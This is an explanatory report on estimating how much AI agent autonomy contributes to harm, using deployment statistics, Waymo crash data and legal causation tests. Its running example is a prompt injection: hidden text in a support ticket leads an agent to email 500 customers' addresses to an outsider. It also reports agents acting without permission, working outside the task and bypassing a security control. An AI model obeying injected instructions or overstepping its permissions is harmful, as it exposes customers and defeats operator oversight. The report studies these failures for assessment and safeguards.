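Many people give an AI system less autonomy when the stakes are higher. A programmer might let an agent tidy test files overnight but require approval for every command that touches customer data. Work on customer data is riskier even with approval, so the supervised tasks look worse in deployment records.

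The agent's record also matters, because operators tend to stop checking work it does well and to require approval again after it fails. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how various failures would affect their willingness to delegate again. Willingness was 2.1 out of 5 for an agent that bypassed a security control, about 0.9 points lower than for other failures.

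The user's skill can bias the comparison in either direction. Experts may delegate more because they write precise instructions and can repair mistakes, which makes autonomy look safer than it is. If beginners delegate more because they can't judge the agent's commands, autonomy will look more dangerous than it is.

Suppose a company has records of 200,000 tasks, half of which its AI agent did autonomously. Its staff mostly let the agent work alone on easy tasks and supervised it on hard ones.

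| | Autonomous tasks | Harmful events | Per 10,000 | Supervised tasks | Harmful events | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90,000 | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 90,000 | 450 | 50 |
| All | 100,000 | 290 | 29 | 100,000 | 452 | 45 |

Autonomy multiplies the risk of harm by five on easy tasks and by four on hard ones. It appears to cut harm by 36% in the bottom row because 90% of the autonomous tasks were easy and 90% of the supervised tasks were hard.

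Stratifying means comparing autonomous and supervised tasks within each row, then combining the rows. At the supervised rates, the 90,000 easy autonomous tasks would have produced 18 harmful events and the 10,000 hard ones 50, for a total of 68. They actually produced 290, so autonomy accounts for 222 of them, or 77%. If the company removed approval from all tasks and the autonomous rates stayed the same, harmful events would rise from the current 742 to 2,100.

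This works only if each row contains enough of both supervised and autonomous tasks. The rate for easy supervised tasks is based on two events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 10,000, so autonomy might multiply the risk on easy tasks by less than two or by about 40. If staff had never supervised an easy task, the records would contain nothing to compare the easy autonomous tasks with.

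The rows also have to separate tasks by whatever staff used to decide which ones the agent would do alone. "Hard" is a crude label, and staff may have picked the safer hard tasks for the agent to do alone. If those tasks would have caused harm at a rate of 25 per 10,000 under supervision, rather than 50, then autonomy multiplied their risk by eight. The stratified estimate would still be too low, and no one could detect the error from the table.

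An analyst should stratify only by facts settled before anyone chose the level of autonomy, such as the type of task and the user's experience. Run length is a bad choice because autonomy can cause harm by lengthening runs, and comparing only runs of equal length would remove that part of the effect.

### The Alibaba customer-service experiment

Companies can avoid these problems by randomizing during ordinary business, as Alibaba did in August 2024 on Taobao, its main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results for 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats.

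Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to a control group. For 17 days, the agent answered routine customer requests on behalf of the first group. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker when it detected a frustrated customer or a question the agent couldn't handle, and the worker could also take over at any time. Workers in the control group answered everything themselves. Alibaba labelled each chat in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the agent, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat with and without it.

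| Chats | Share of all chats | Effect on duration | Effect on rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent | 5.8% | −15% | −0.41 |
| Unsuitable, so a person answered | 94.2% | −2% | +0.09 |
| All | 100% | −3% | +0.06, not significant |

These estimates rely on the random assignment of workers. Wang and colleagues also compared each worker's performance with that worker's own performance in the two weeks before the experiment. The agent had no statistically significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. However, the estimate for suitable chats was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, and an hour-by-hour analysis found a significant rise of 2.5 points. Customers rated only 17% of chats, so the ratings may not represent all customers.

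As the middle row shows, workers with an agent switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers liked those chats slightly better. An analyst who examined only the agent's chats would have found a loss in quality and missed the small gain on the other 94%.

The experiment does not estimate the effect of autonomy, because it compares people working alone with people supervising an agent, and no agent worked unsupervised.

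Wang and colleagues then asked when human intervention works. They sorted 11,069 suitable chats from the agent's group by how each had gone, and paired each with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone. To find the pairs, they used a statistical model to combine twelve variables into a single score and matched chats with nearly equal scores. The variables included the customer's problem, the worker's earlier ratings, and a language model's rating of how upset and urgent the first message was.

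| What happened in the chat | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's ability | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| Agent finished without a person | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

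The paper reports the last drop in duration as 64.6% because it treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage change. This approximation works for small changes, but here the true figure is 48%.

All the results in this second table depend on the matching. Wang and colleagues conclude that people are less effective at rescuing chats with frustrated customers, partly because workers put less effort into them. Workers did send fewer messages in these chats, about 9 per chat compared with 10 after a technical problem. But frustration develops during a chat, and the matching used only what was known at the start. All 954 customers in that row had become frustrated, while the control customers matched to them had only begun in a similar mood, and many presumably stayed calm. So ratings would be lower in the agent's group even if the workers had handled every rescue perfectly.

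The four rating effects average −0.45 when weighted by number of chats, close to the randomized estimate of −0.41. This suggests the matched estimate is about right overall, but the estimates in individual rows could still be wrong, since their errors could cancel out in the average.

The 3,874 chats that the agent finished are also an unrepresentative sample of unsupervised work, because they include only chats in which the software did not trigger a handover and the worker saw no reason to step in. An unsupervised agent would have had to finish the other 7,195 too, and nobody knows how those would have gone. To find out what supervision prevents, Alibaba would have to disable or delay the handover in a random sample of chats.

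### Incident reports without a count of tasks

Most agent users are not in anyone's experiment, and public evidence about them comes largely from complaints. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent departed from what its user expected. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, including three types that bear directly on autonomy:

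- The agent did work outside the task in 498 cases, or 7.5%.
- It took a consequential action without asking permission in 276, or 4.2%.
- It asked needlessly in 81, or 1.2%.

These are shares of reported failures, so the 4.2% figure doesn't mean that agents act without permission in 4.2% of tasks. No one can calculate that rate from these data, because the number of tasks is unknown. If the posters had run 100,000 tasks between them, 276 cases would be a rate of 28 per 10,000 tasks. If they had run 10 million, the rate would be 0.28 per 10,000.

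The shares also don't show which failures are most common. Failures to ask outnumber needless questions by more than three to one, but few people write a post about a needless question. Mittal and colleagues tested this by showing their 73 survey participants examples of each type of failure and asking whether they had experienced it. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking by experience (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). For example, 15 of 17 participants had experienced an agent giving in to a user's mistaken view, but this failure made up only 1.4% of those on Reddit. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, so complaints may undercount the worst harms.

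Formal incident databases have the same gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 incidents from two public collections and rated the system's autonomy as low in 453 and high in 242. The collections go back to 2016, and people have used far more chatbots than agents in that time, so these counts don't show that low autonomy is more dangerous.

Comparing the types of failure is more informative. People saw the problem but had no time to stop it in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and in 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1%). This is consistent with autonomy removing chances to intervene. But part of the gap follows from the definition of autonomy, because the researchers rated it by whether a person took part in each step. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later, more capable systems, so even this comparison mixes the effects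 of autonomy and capability.

Incident collections are still the best place to learn that a type of failure exists and how it unfolds. A company can use them to decide what to test and which safeguards to try, and then measure the failure rate on its own tasks.

### Driving automation, where there are miles

Researchers can calculate crash rates for some automated cars because they know how far the cars have driven. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with nobody at the wheel. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the study's main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

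*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar result when it compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but the result varied by city. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

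These are good reasons to think that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on those roads, but they are weak evidence about the effect of autonomy, because the comparison changes the driver, the sensors and the vehicle at once. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) separates out part of the vehicle's contribution. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of human drivers in general and 90% lower than those of human drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance features. So newer vehicles explain only a little of Waymo's advantage.

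Researchers could isolate the effect of autonomy by comparing the same Waymo system with and without a safety driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened in driverless operation and the other 25 under supervision. But companies don't have to report their mileage to the federal government, or whether a person was supervising, and Waymo volunteers only its driverless miles, so its supervised crash rate is unknown. The supervised cars crashed about twice as often per mile as the driverless ones if they drove 10 million miles, but about half as often if they drove 40 million.

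California does collect mileage for supervised tests. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used it to compare crash rates within San Francisco. Supervised automated cars crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. These opposite results make it hard to see an effect of removing the safety driver, and Chen and Shladover say the samples were too small for firm conclusions.

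The supervised figures also pool several companies and mostly come from earlier years. California issues permits in stages, starting with a safety driver in the car, so driverless miles tend to come from later software that has already done well under supervision. The same bias arises when an office manager stops checking an agent with a good record.

Comparing different levels of automation is an even worse way to estimate the effect of autonomy. Level 2 systems, which many ordinary cars have, can steer and control speed but need a driver who is ready to take over at any moment. Level 4 systems, such as Waymo's, need no human supervision under set conditions. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The contrast with Waymo's 68% can't be attributed to human supervision alone, because the Level 4 cars also have more capable software and belong to professionally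 managed fleets that serve chosen areas, while the evidence on partial automation comes largely from older BMWs and Nissans that their owners drive wherever they like. Supervision may still explain part of the difference, since IIHS warns that it is monotonous and that drivers trust these systems too much.

Tesla compares its cars under supervised automation with its cars under manual driving, which keeps the vehicle the same, and calls this the "most direct and statistically valid comparison". But drivers choose when to switch the automation on. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the most dangerous highways can have about five times the fatality rate of the safest ones, so automation could look much safer if people mainly use it on interstates. Even a perfect version of Tesla's comparison would measure the benefit of supervised automation over manual driving. It couldn't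 show what the supervision adds, because it includes no unsupervised cars.

### When some of the miles are missing

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compensates for missing mileage data with a method that agent researchers could also use. A rear-end crash between two human drivers involves one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars across all human drivers is 1. If cars are hit from behind in proportion to how much they drive, the number of times automated cars are struck can stand in for their mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck.

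For agents, server outages could serve the same purpose as being struck from behind. Suppose users report 300 outages during autonomous work and 100 during supervised work. If outages are equally likely in any hour of either kind of work, agents spent about three times as many hours working autonomously as under supervision. If the same users report 900 deleted files from autonomous work and 100 from supervised work, deletions were about three times as frequent per hour of autonomous work. The estimate would be wrong if people who supervise an agent are more likely to notice and report an outage. It also doesn't correct for differences in the tasks people choose for each kind of work.

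Jang also shows how inconsistent records can mislead. For a driverless crash, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who counted only "None" as driverless would find 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Empty cars also distort injury comparisons, because they have no passengers to injure. This accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries between automated and human-driven cars.

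### The records an operator needs

An operator can avoid most of these problems by recording the right facts for every task, including the vast majority where nothing goes wrong.

| Record | What it should contain | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | Every task, with its type, difficulty and stakes rated before it starts | Rates of harm, and fair comparisons between similar tasks |
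| Autonomy granted | The setting, who chose it and why | Adjustment for how people delegate |
| Autonomy exercised | The number of actions since a person was last involved | Detection of agents that ignore their limits |
| Approvals | Each request, the decision and the time taken | An estimate of what reviewers prevent or miss |
| Access | Tools, credentials and data within reach | Separation of autonomy from access |
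| System | Model version, harness version and other safeguards | Separation of autonomy from capability |
| Outcome | Harm, date, severity, whether anyone could undo it, and who bore it | Attributable fractions, by number and by cost |

Existing incident databases lack much of this information. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* notes that neither of its two sources records the level of autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether an approval step existed, or whether the outcome was reversible.

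As in a trial, the operator should search both kinds of task for harm with equal effort, for example by inspecting a random sample of finished tasks of each kind.

Even complete records won't include every reason why someone trusted an agent with one task and not another, so the operator should also randomize some of the choices. In the invented company, staff could continue to delegate as they like while the software adds an approval step to a random 5% of the 100,000 autonomous tasks. Those 5,000 tasks would produce 14 or 15 harmful events if approval prevented nothing, and 3 or 4 if the stratified estimate is right. A difference that large would usually be visible, and the company would need reviewers only for those 5,000 tasks.

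## Applying the but-for and NESS tests to autonomy

Trials and deployment records show how often autonomy leads to harm across many tasks, but a customer who has lost her data wants to know what caused that one loss. Tort law, under which people sue over injuries, has two main tests for finding the causes of a single event, and an assessor can apply both to AI agents.

### A data leak with four causes

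Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases.

Suppose a company's AI agent answers support tickets. A stranger sends a ticket containing hidden instructions to look up 500 customers' addresses and email them to an outside account. The agent does so, and nobody checks its outgoing mail. The assessor applies the test by changing one factor at a time.

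| Change | What would have happened | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model too weak to carry out the instructions | The agent looks up no addresses | Yes, capability |
| Remove access to customer records | The agent has no addresses to send | Yes, access |
| Remove the hidden text from the ticket | The agent answers an ordinary question | Yes, the malicious text |
| Have a careful person approve outgoing mail | She refuses to send the list | Yes, the missing check |

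All four factors pass the but-for test. The test gives only a yes or no for each, so it can't show that autonomy mattered more than access. It also can't divide the harm among the factors, because any one of the four changes would have protected all 500 customers.

The list could also be much longer, since the leak depended on the company having customers and on the stranger knowing its address. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. A road engineer might blame the sharp curve, a politician the legal drinking age, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Halpern thinks they can all be right, because people look for causes to learn what to change, and these people can change different things. A company investigating the leak should list the factors it controls. It can't stop strangers from sending malicious tickets,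 but it can change the other three.

### A reviewer who would have approved anyway

The last row of the table assumes a careful reviewer. Suppose instead that the only person available to check outgoing mail approves every request within a second. The list would still have gone out if she had reviewed it, so the missing check is no longer a but-for cause, although the other three factors still are.

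That answer is right for a manager deciding whether to restore the approval step with this reviewer, because the step would not have prevented the leak. But it is a strange answer to whether the company's choice to let the agent work alone contributed to the leak, since the email went out because nobody had to approve it, and the reviewer took no part. It would also give the company a better excuse if its reviewers were worse.

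If the assessor instead compares the agent with the best feasible supervision, as described earlier, the missing check is a but-for cause again.

### Two agents that delete the same records

Two teams at the company each run an agent that tidies the customer database. Both agents mistake a customer's records for duplicates, and their deletion commands run at the same moment. There is no backup. If the first agent had needed approval and a reviewer had refused, the second would still have deleted the records, and vice versa. So neither agent's command or autonomy is a but-for cause of the loss.

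Assessors who applied the but-for test to each agent separately would therefore record in an incident database that neither agent caused the loss. The test gives a more sensible answer if they change both agents together. If both had needed a careful person's approval, the records would have survived, so the company's general policy of letting agents delete without approval is a but-for cause. This result helps the company choose a policy, but it doesn't show whether either team's agent was a cause.

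Timing can produce the same problem. Suppose the first agent's command runs at 2:00 and the second agent's command runs at 2:01, when nothing is left to delete. The first agent plainly destroyed the records. But without its command, the second agent's command would have destroyed them a minute later, so neither agent is a but-for cause of the loss.

The legal scholar Richard Wright grouped these situations as overdetermined causation. He distinguished duplicative cases, where two sufficient factors act together, from preemptive cases, where one takes effect before the other can. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with automated agents that run two factories upstream of a village. One factory makes speakers and the other makes medicines, and the waste from either can make the water undrinkable on its own.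 Both factories cause the shortage of drinking water if they start together, but if the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it alone is the cause. Sarmiento and colleagues complain that most work on programming ethics into machines leaves out such cases, although they are common in real life.

### The NESS test

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test deals with these cases. A factor is a cause under this test if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the idea in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, and Wright developed it in a series of papers from 1985. Rothman's sufficient causes of disease, introduced earlier, rest on much the same idea.

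The assessor applies the test in three steps:

1. List the conditions that actually held.
2. Choose a set of them that is enough to produce the harm.
3. Take the factor out of the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the factor is a cause.

The but-for test requires that the harm could not have happened without the factor. The NESS test requires only that one set of conditions could not have produced the harm without the factor, even if another set would have. Wright calls this "weak necessity".

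| Case | Sufficient set of actual conditions | Causes under NESS | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak, careful reviewer available | Capable model, access, malicious text, no check | All four | All four |
| Data leak, careless reviewer available | The same four | All four | All except the missing check |
| Two deletions at once | First command and no backup; or second command and no backup | Both commands, and the missing backup | Only the missing backup |
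| First deletion a minute earlier | First command, records present when it ran, no backup | First command, and the missing backup | Only the missing backup |

In the third row, the first agent's command and the missing backup are together enough to lose the records. Without the command, the missing backup is not enough, so the command is a cause. The second agent's command is a cause for the same reason. In the last row, the second agent's command is not a cause, because the records were already gone when it ran.

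In the second row, a capable model, access, the malicious text and the lack of a check were together enough for the leak. If a check had been required, the mail would have gone out only if somebody approved it, and nobody did. The reviewer's habit of approving everything would have led to an approval, but the habit is not itself an approval. The missing check is therefore a cause.

A defender of the company could reply that the reviewer's careless habit was also an actual condition. Together with the model, the access and the malicious text, it was enough for a leak whether or not anyone had to approve the mail. If the assessor treats the habit as a fixed background fact, the missing check adds nothing to this set of conditions and does not count as a cause. The NESS test can therefore give either answer, depending on what "sufficient" means.

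The test also doesn't show which causes matter more than others. All four factors in the ordinary data leak still count equally as causes.

### What makes a set sufficient

Halpern objects to the NESS test mainly because Wright never defines "sufficient" precisely. In his variation on one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons a cup of tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. David's shot killed her, but poisoning the tea and drinking it together still seem to be a sufficient set for death, and the poisoning is a necessary part of that set.

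Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient for her death, because if Pamela drank the poison, she would end up dead whether or not she was alive at that point. He adds that some people might be immune to the poison, or someone might have given her an antidote. The set might then also have to include the facts that she wasn't immune and received no antidote, and Halpern sees no obvious place to stop adding conditions.

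The same objection applies to the late deletion. Whenever an agent runs that command and there is no backup, the records are gone afterwards, even if there was nothing left to delete. The command and the missing backup therefore look sufficient for the loss, which would make the second agent a cause. The table avoided this result only by adding the condition that the records were present when the command ran, and the test as worded does not require that condition.

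In his 2008 paper, Halpern proposes a stricter definition, under which a set is "strongly sufficient" if it remains sufficient no matter which other true facts about the case the assessor adds. One such fact is that the second agent's command removed no records. The command, the missing backup and that fact alone are not enough to conclude that the records are gone, so the set isn't strongly sufficient and the second agent is not a cause.

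This works only if the incident description includes what each command did. A log that lists two identical deletion commands doesn't show which of them destroyed anything. Companies should log each command and how many records it removed.

The answer can also depend on which alternatives the assessor considers. Halpern discusses another of Wright's examples, in which one factory discharges 15 units of waste, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. The first discharge is a but-for cause. In Halpern's analysis, the second is not a cause if the first factory could only have discharged 15 units or none, but it is a cause if the first factory could have discharged 4, because the injury would then have depended on the second discharge.

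Autonomy raises the same issue because it has levels. Suppose two agents overload a database that fails at 14,000 queries a minute. The first sends 15,000 and the second sends 13,000. The second agent is not a cause of the failure if the operators could only switch the first agent on or off, but it is a cause if they could have made the first agent ask permission after every 4,000 queries. An assessor who records autonomy only as present or absent could miss a cause.

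### Beckers's counterfactual repair

In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), the philosopher Sander Beckers argues that Halpern's stricter definition is still wrong. In his example, a supervisor will shoot the victim if a trainee assassin loses his nerve. The trainee does, and the supervisor shoots. The victim would have lived without the supervisor's shot, but under Halpern's definition the shot is not a cause. Likewise, if a check existed and the careless reviewer approved the leak, her approval would not count as a cause.

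Beckers defines sufficiency one step at a time. He describes an incident with equations that give the result of each step, and a set is sufficient for a result if fixing its members guarantees that result whatever happens to everything else in the model. A factor can then cause a harm through a chain of steps. For the careless reviewer, two equations are enough:

- The mail goes out if there is no check or if the reviewer approves it.
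- The reviewer approves it if there is a check.

There was no check. By the first equation, the absence of a check guarantees that the mail goes out, and nothing guarantees it if the assessor removes that absence from the set of conditions. The absence of a check is therefore a cause of the mail going out, which is a cause of the leak. The reviewer's habit no longer prevents this conclusion, because the definition treats her approval as a separate event that might or might not have happened.

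The same rules give an absurd result in the opposite case. Suppose there was a check, and the reviewer approved the mail. By the second equation, the check led to her approval. By the first, her approval led to the mail going out. Under the NESS test, a cause of a cause is also a cause of the final result, so the company helped cause the leak by installing a check. Beckers finds a similar result for two assassins in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023). If one holds his fire and the other kills the victim, holding fire counts as a cause of the death.

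His solution, the counterfactual NESS test, adds a comparison with what would have happened had the factor been different. The assessor traces the route from the factor to the harm, then changes the factor and traces the new route. The factor is a cause if, under at least one such change, it would not have produced the harm along the original route or any part of it.

| What happened | Actual route | Route after the change | Is it a cause? |
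|---|---|---|---|
| There was no check | No check → mail goes out | Check → approval → mail goes out | Yes, because the new route needs an approval that was not part of the old one |
| There was a check, and the reviewer approved | Check → approval → mail goes out | No check → mail goes out | No, because the new route is a shortened version of the old one |

In the second row, the reviewer's approval is still a cause, since the agent could not have sent the mail without it. The repaired test therefore gives a reasonable answer in both cases. Letting the agent send mail unchecked contributed to the leak, even though the reviewer would have approved the mail. When the reviewer did approve it, her approval contributed to the leak, but the existence of the approval step did not.

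A company still needs the but-for test to estimate how many leaks an approval step would prevent, and it would be wrong to count the case of the careless reviewer. The NESS tests are better for explaining how a particular leak happened, because the explanation shouldn't depend on what an uninvolved reviewer might have done.

### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler proposed measuring a factor's degree of responsibility for a harm. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0, and a cause scores 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on that factor.

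Halpern explains this with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to switch before any one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

Applied to the agents, the scheme gives these results:

| Case | Factor | Changes needed first | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
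| Data leak, careful reviewer | Each of the four factors | 0 | 1 |
| Data leak, careless reviewer | The missing check | 1 (make the reviewer careful) | 1/2 |
| Two deletions at once | Each agent's command | 1 (stop the other agent) | 1/2 |
| Two deletions at once | The missing backup | 0 | 1 |

The degrees are not shares of the harm, because they don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 4 for the ordinary data leak, 2 for the two deletions, and 6 for the 6–5 election. The Shapley method, which is designed to divide a total, would give each factor in the ordinary leak a quarter. A degree of 1/2 for the missing check doesn't mean that an approval step would have protected 250 of the 500 customers, since with the careless reviewer it would have protected none.

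A command's degree also falls when more agents make the same mistake. If ten agents had deleted the records at once, each command would have a degree of 1/10, although the first agent behaved as before. A company shouldn't treat the lower degree as evidence that each agent had become safer.

Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests variations, such as giving some factors more weight or making the degree fall faster as N grows. His results also depend on which hypothetical changes the model allows. For example, the degree of 1/2 for the missing check is based on the assumption that the reviewer approves every request unless someone makes her more careful.

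Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should expect given what they know. Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

An assessor may be in a similar position after a leak. Suppose nobody knows which reviewer would have been on duty, and there is a 70% chance that she would have been careful. The missing check's expected degree of responsibility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85. The 70% is the probability of necessity discussed earlier. The two numbers differ because the degree of responsibility is 1/2, not zero, in cases where the check would have prevented nothing.

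A person's degree of blame depends on what knowledge we attribute to them. Halpern gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is zero given what the doctor knew, but high given what the doctor should have known. A manager who removed an approval step without reading about malicious instructions in incoming text is in much the same position.

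Beckers (2023) proposes a different measure for AI systems, based mainly on how much the person or team acting believed the action would raise the probability of the outcome. Suppose one team knows that the other team's agent almost never deletes anything, so it believes that giving its own agent free rein greatly increases the chance of a loss. The other team expects the records to disappear anyway. If both agents delete them, the other team is less responsible by Beckers's measure, while the Chockler–Halpern degree would be 1/2 for each agent's command.

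### Audita and groups of agents

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) apply these ideas to groups of agents, such as planning software and robots that send one another commands in a factory. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system stores the signed messages in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

After an accident, Audita first checks whether each command had its intended effect and whether that effect contributed to the harm. This step would rule out the late deletion. Audita then assigns each remaining command a degree of responsibility, using a later version of a definition of causation by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It also treats required actions that nobody took, such as an order to halt, as possible causes. Before reporting a cause, it reruns the incident without that cause to check that the risk of harm falls.

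Du and Chen prove that their test finds the same causes as the NESS test in what they call monotone models, where adding a command or an omission can never prevent the harm. The proof starts with the minimal sets of actual conditions that are sufficient for the harm. Preventing the harm means removing at least one condition from every such set. Audita searches for combinations of removals that prevent the harm and in which every removal is needed. Each condition's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such combination that includes it.

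In the example of the two simultaneous deletions, each command forms a sufficient set with the missing backup. Adding a backup breaks both sets, so the missing backup has a degree of 1. The other way to break both is to remove both commands, so each command has a degree of 1/2. Du and Chen show that a condition belongs to a smallest sufficient set exactly when it belongs to a smallest combination of conditions that must change to break every such set, so the two tests always agree on what the causes are.

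The proof doesn't cover models where the same factor can both cause and prevent harm. An approval step is sometimes such a factor, since it can stop a leak but also delay an urgent security patch.

Du and Chen tested Audita on live and simulated failures. The live failures came from a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with some faults inserted deliberately. The simulated failures were robot accidents with structures based on 42 public accident records. The error is the total difference between the degrees a method reported and the correct ones.

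| Method | Error on live failures | Average error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Shapley division | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language model that reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |

Changing one step at a time is essentially a but-for test, and it did worst where the theory predicts, when either of two commands was enough to cause an accident. Its error there was 1.000, because removing either command alone did not prevent the accident. When an accident was nobody's fault, the language models assigned blame every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". Audita assigned no blame in 300 such cases.

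Joint causes were also the norm. In 138 of the 145 live failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent meant to combine the answers properly, so a report naming only one agent would have been incomplete.

The perfect score on simulated accidents mostly shows that Audita applies its general theory of responsibility correctly, because Du and Chen derived the correct answers from the same theory. It doesn't show that a court or an accident investigator would agree with the results. On 184 existing logs that Audita could not rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent in 41%, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. On live failures with the smallest of the three models tested, the Shapley division was more accurate than Audita.

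Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. With a model hosted by another company, they may get only statistical evidence.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it didn't blame anyone wrongly.
- Nobody steals the keys that agents use to sign messages.

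The second assumption fails if a company's agents edit shared files without sending messages. Audita also needs a definite harmful event, so it can't handle damage that builds up gradually. The evidence so far includes no physical robots or agents in commercial use.

### Factual cause and legal responsibility

One of Du and Chen's experiments shows why causing a harm differs from being legally responsible for it. A malicious agent waited for a routine message from an innocent agent, then issued a harmful command. If the innocent agent had stayed silent, no harm would have followed, so its message was a but-for cause. Across 600 incidents built on this trick and a related one, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility was always 1. Audita never found it at fault, because the agent had broken no rule.

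Audita separates these questions as negligence law does. A person suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm. The tests in this section cover only causation. In the data leak, the stranger, the company and the model's developer each did something without which the leak would not have happened. The stranger meant to steal the addresses. The company may have been careless to let an agent with access to customer records send mail unchecked. The developer made a model that can follow complicated instructions, which is not careless in itself.

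Changing the rules can therefore change who is at fault without changing what caused the harm. When Du and Chen varied the standard of conduct but kept the facts of each incident the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases.

### California's AB 316

California Civil Code section 1714.46, created by AB 316, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. AB 316 came into force on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

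In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, but it gave one example of an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

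Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still dispute it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The final text explicitly allows evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability.

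The company in the data leak therefore could not escape liability by arguing that its agent decided on its own to send the addresses. It could apparently still argue that its reviewer would have approved the mail anyway, because that bears on causation. Whether this argument succeeded could depend on whether the court used only the but-for test or something closer to NESS.

The law also doesn't prevent a risk assessor from attributing harm to autonomy. If an assessor finds that autonomy accounts for 83% of an agent's harmful events, that is a reason to supervise the agent. Under AB 316, the company can't use that finding to shift the blame to the agent.

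### The European presumptions

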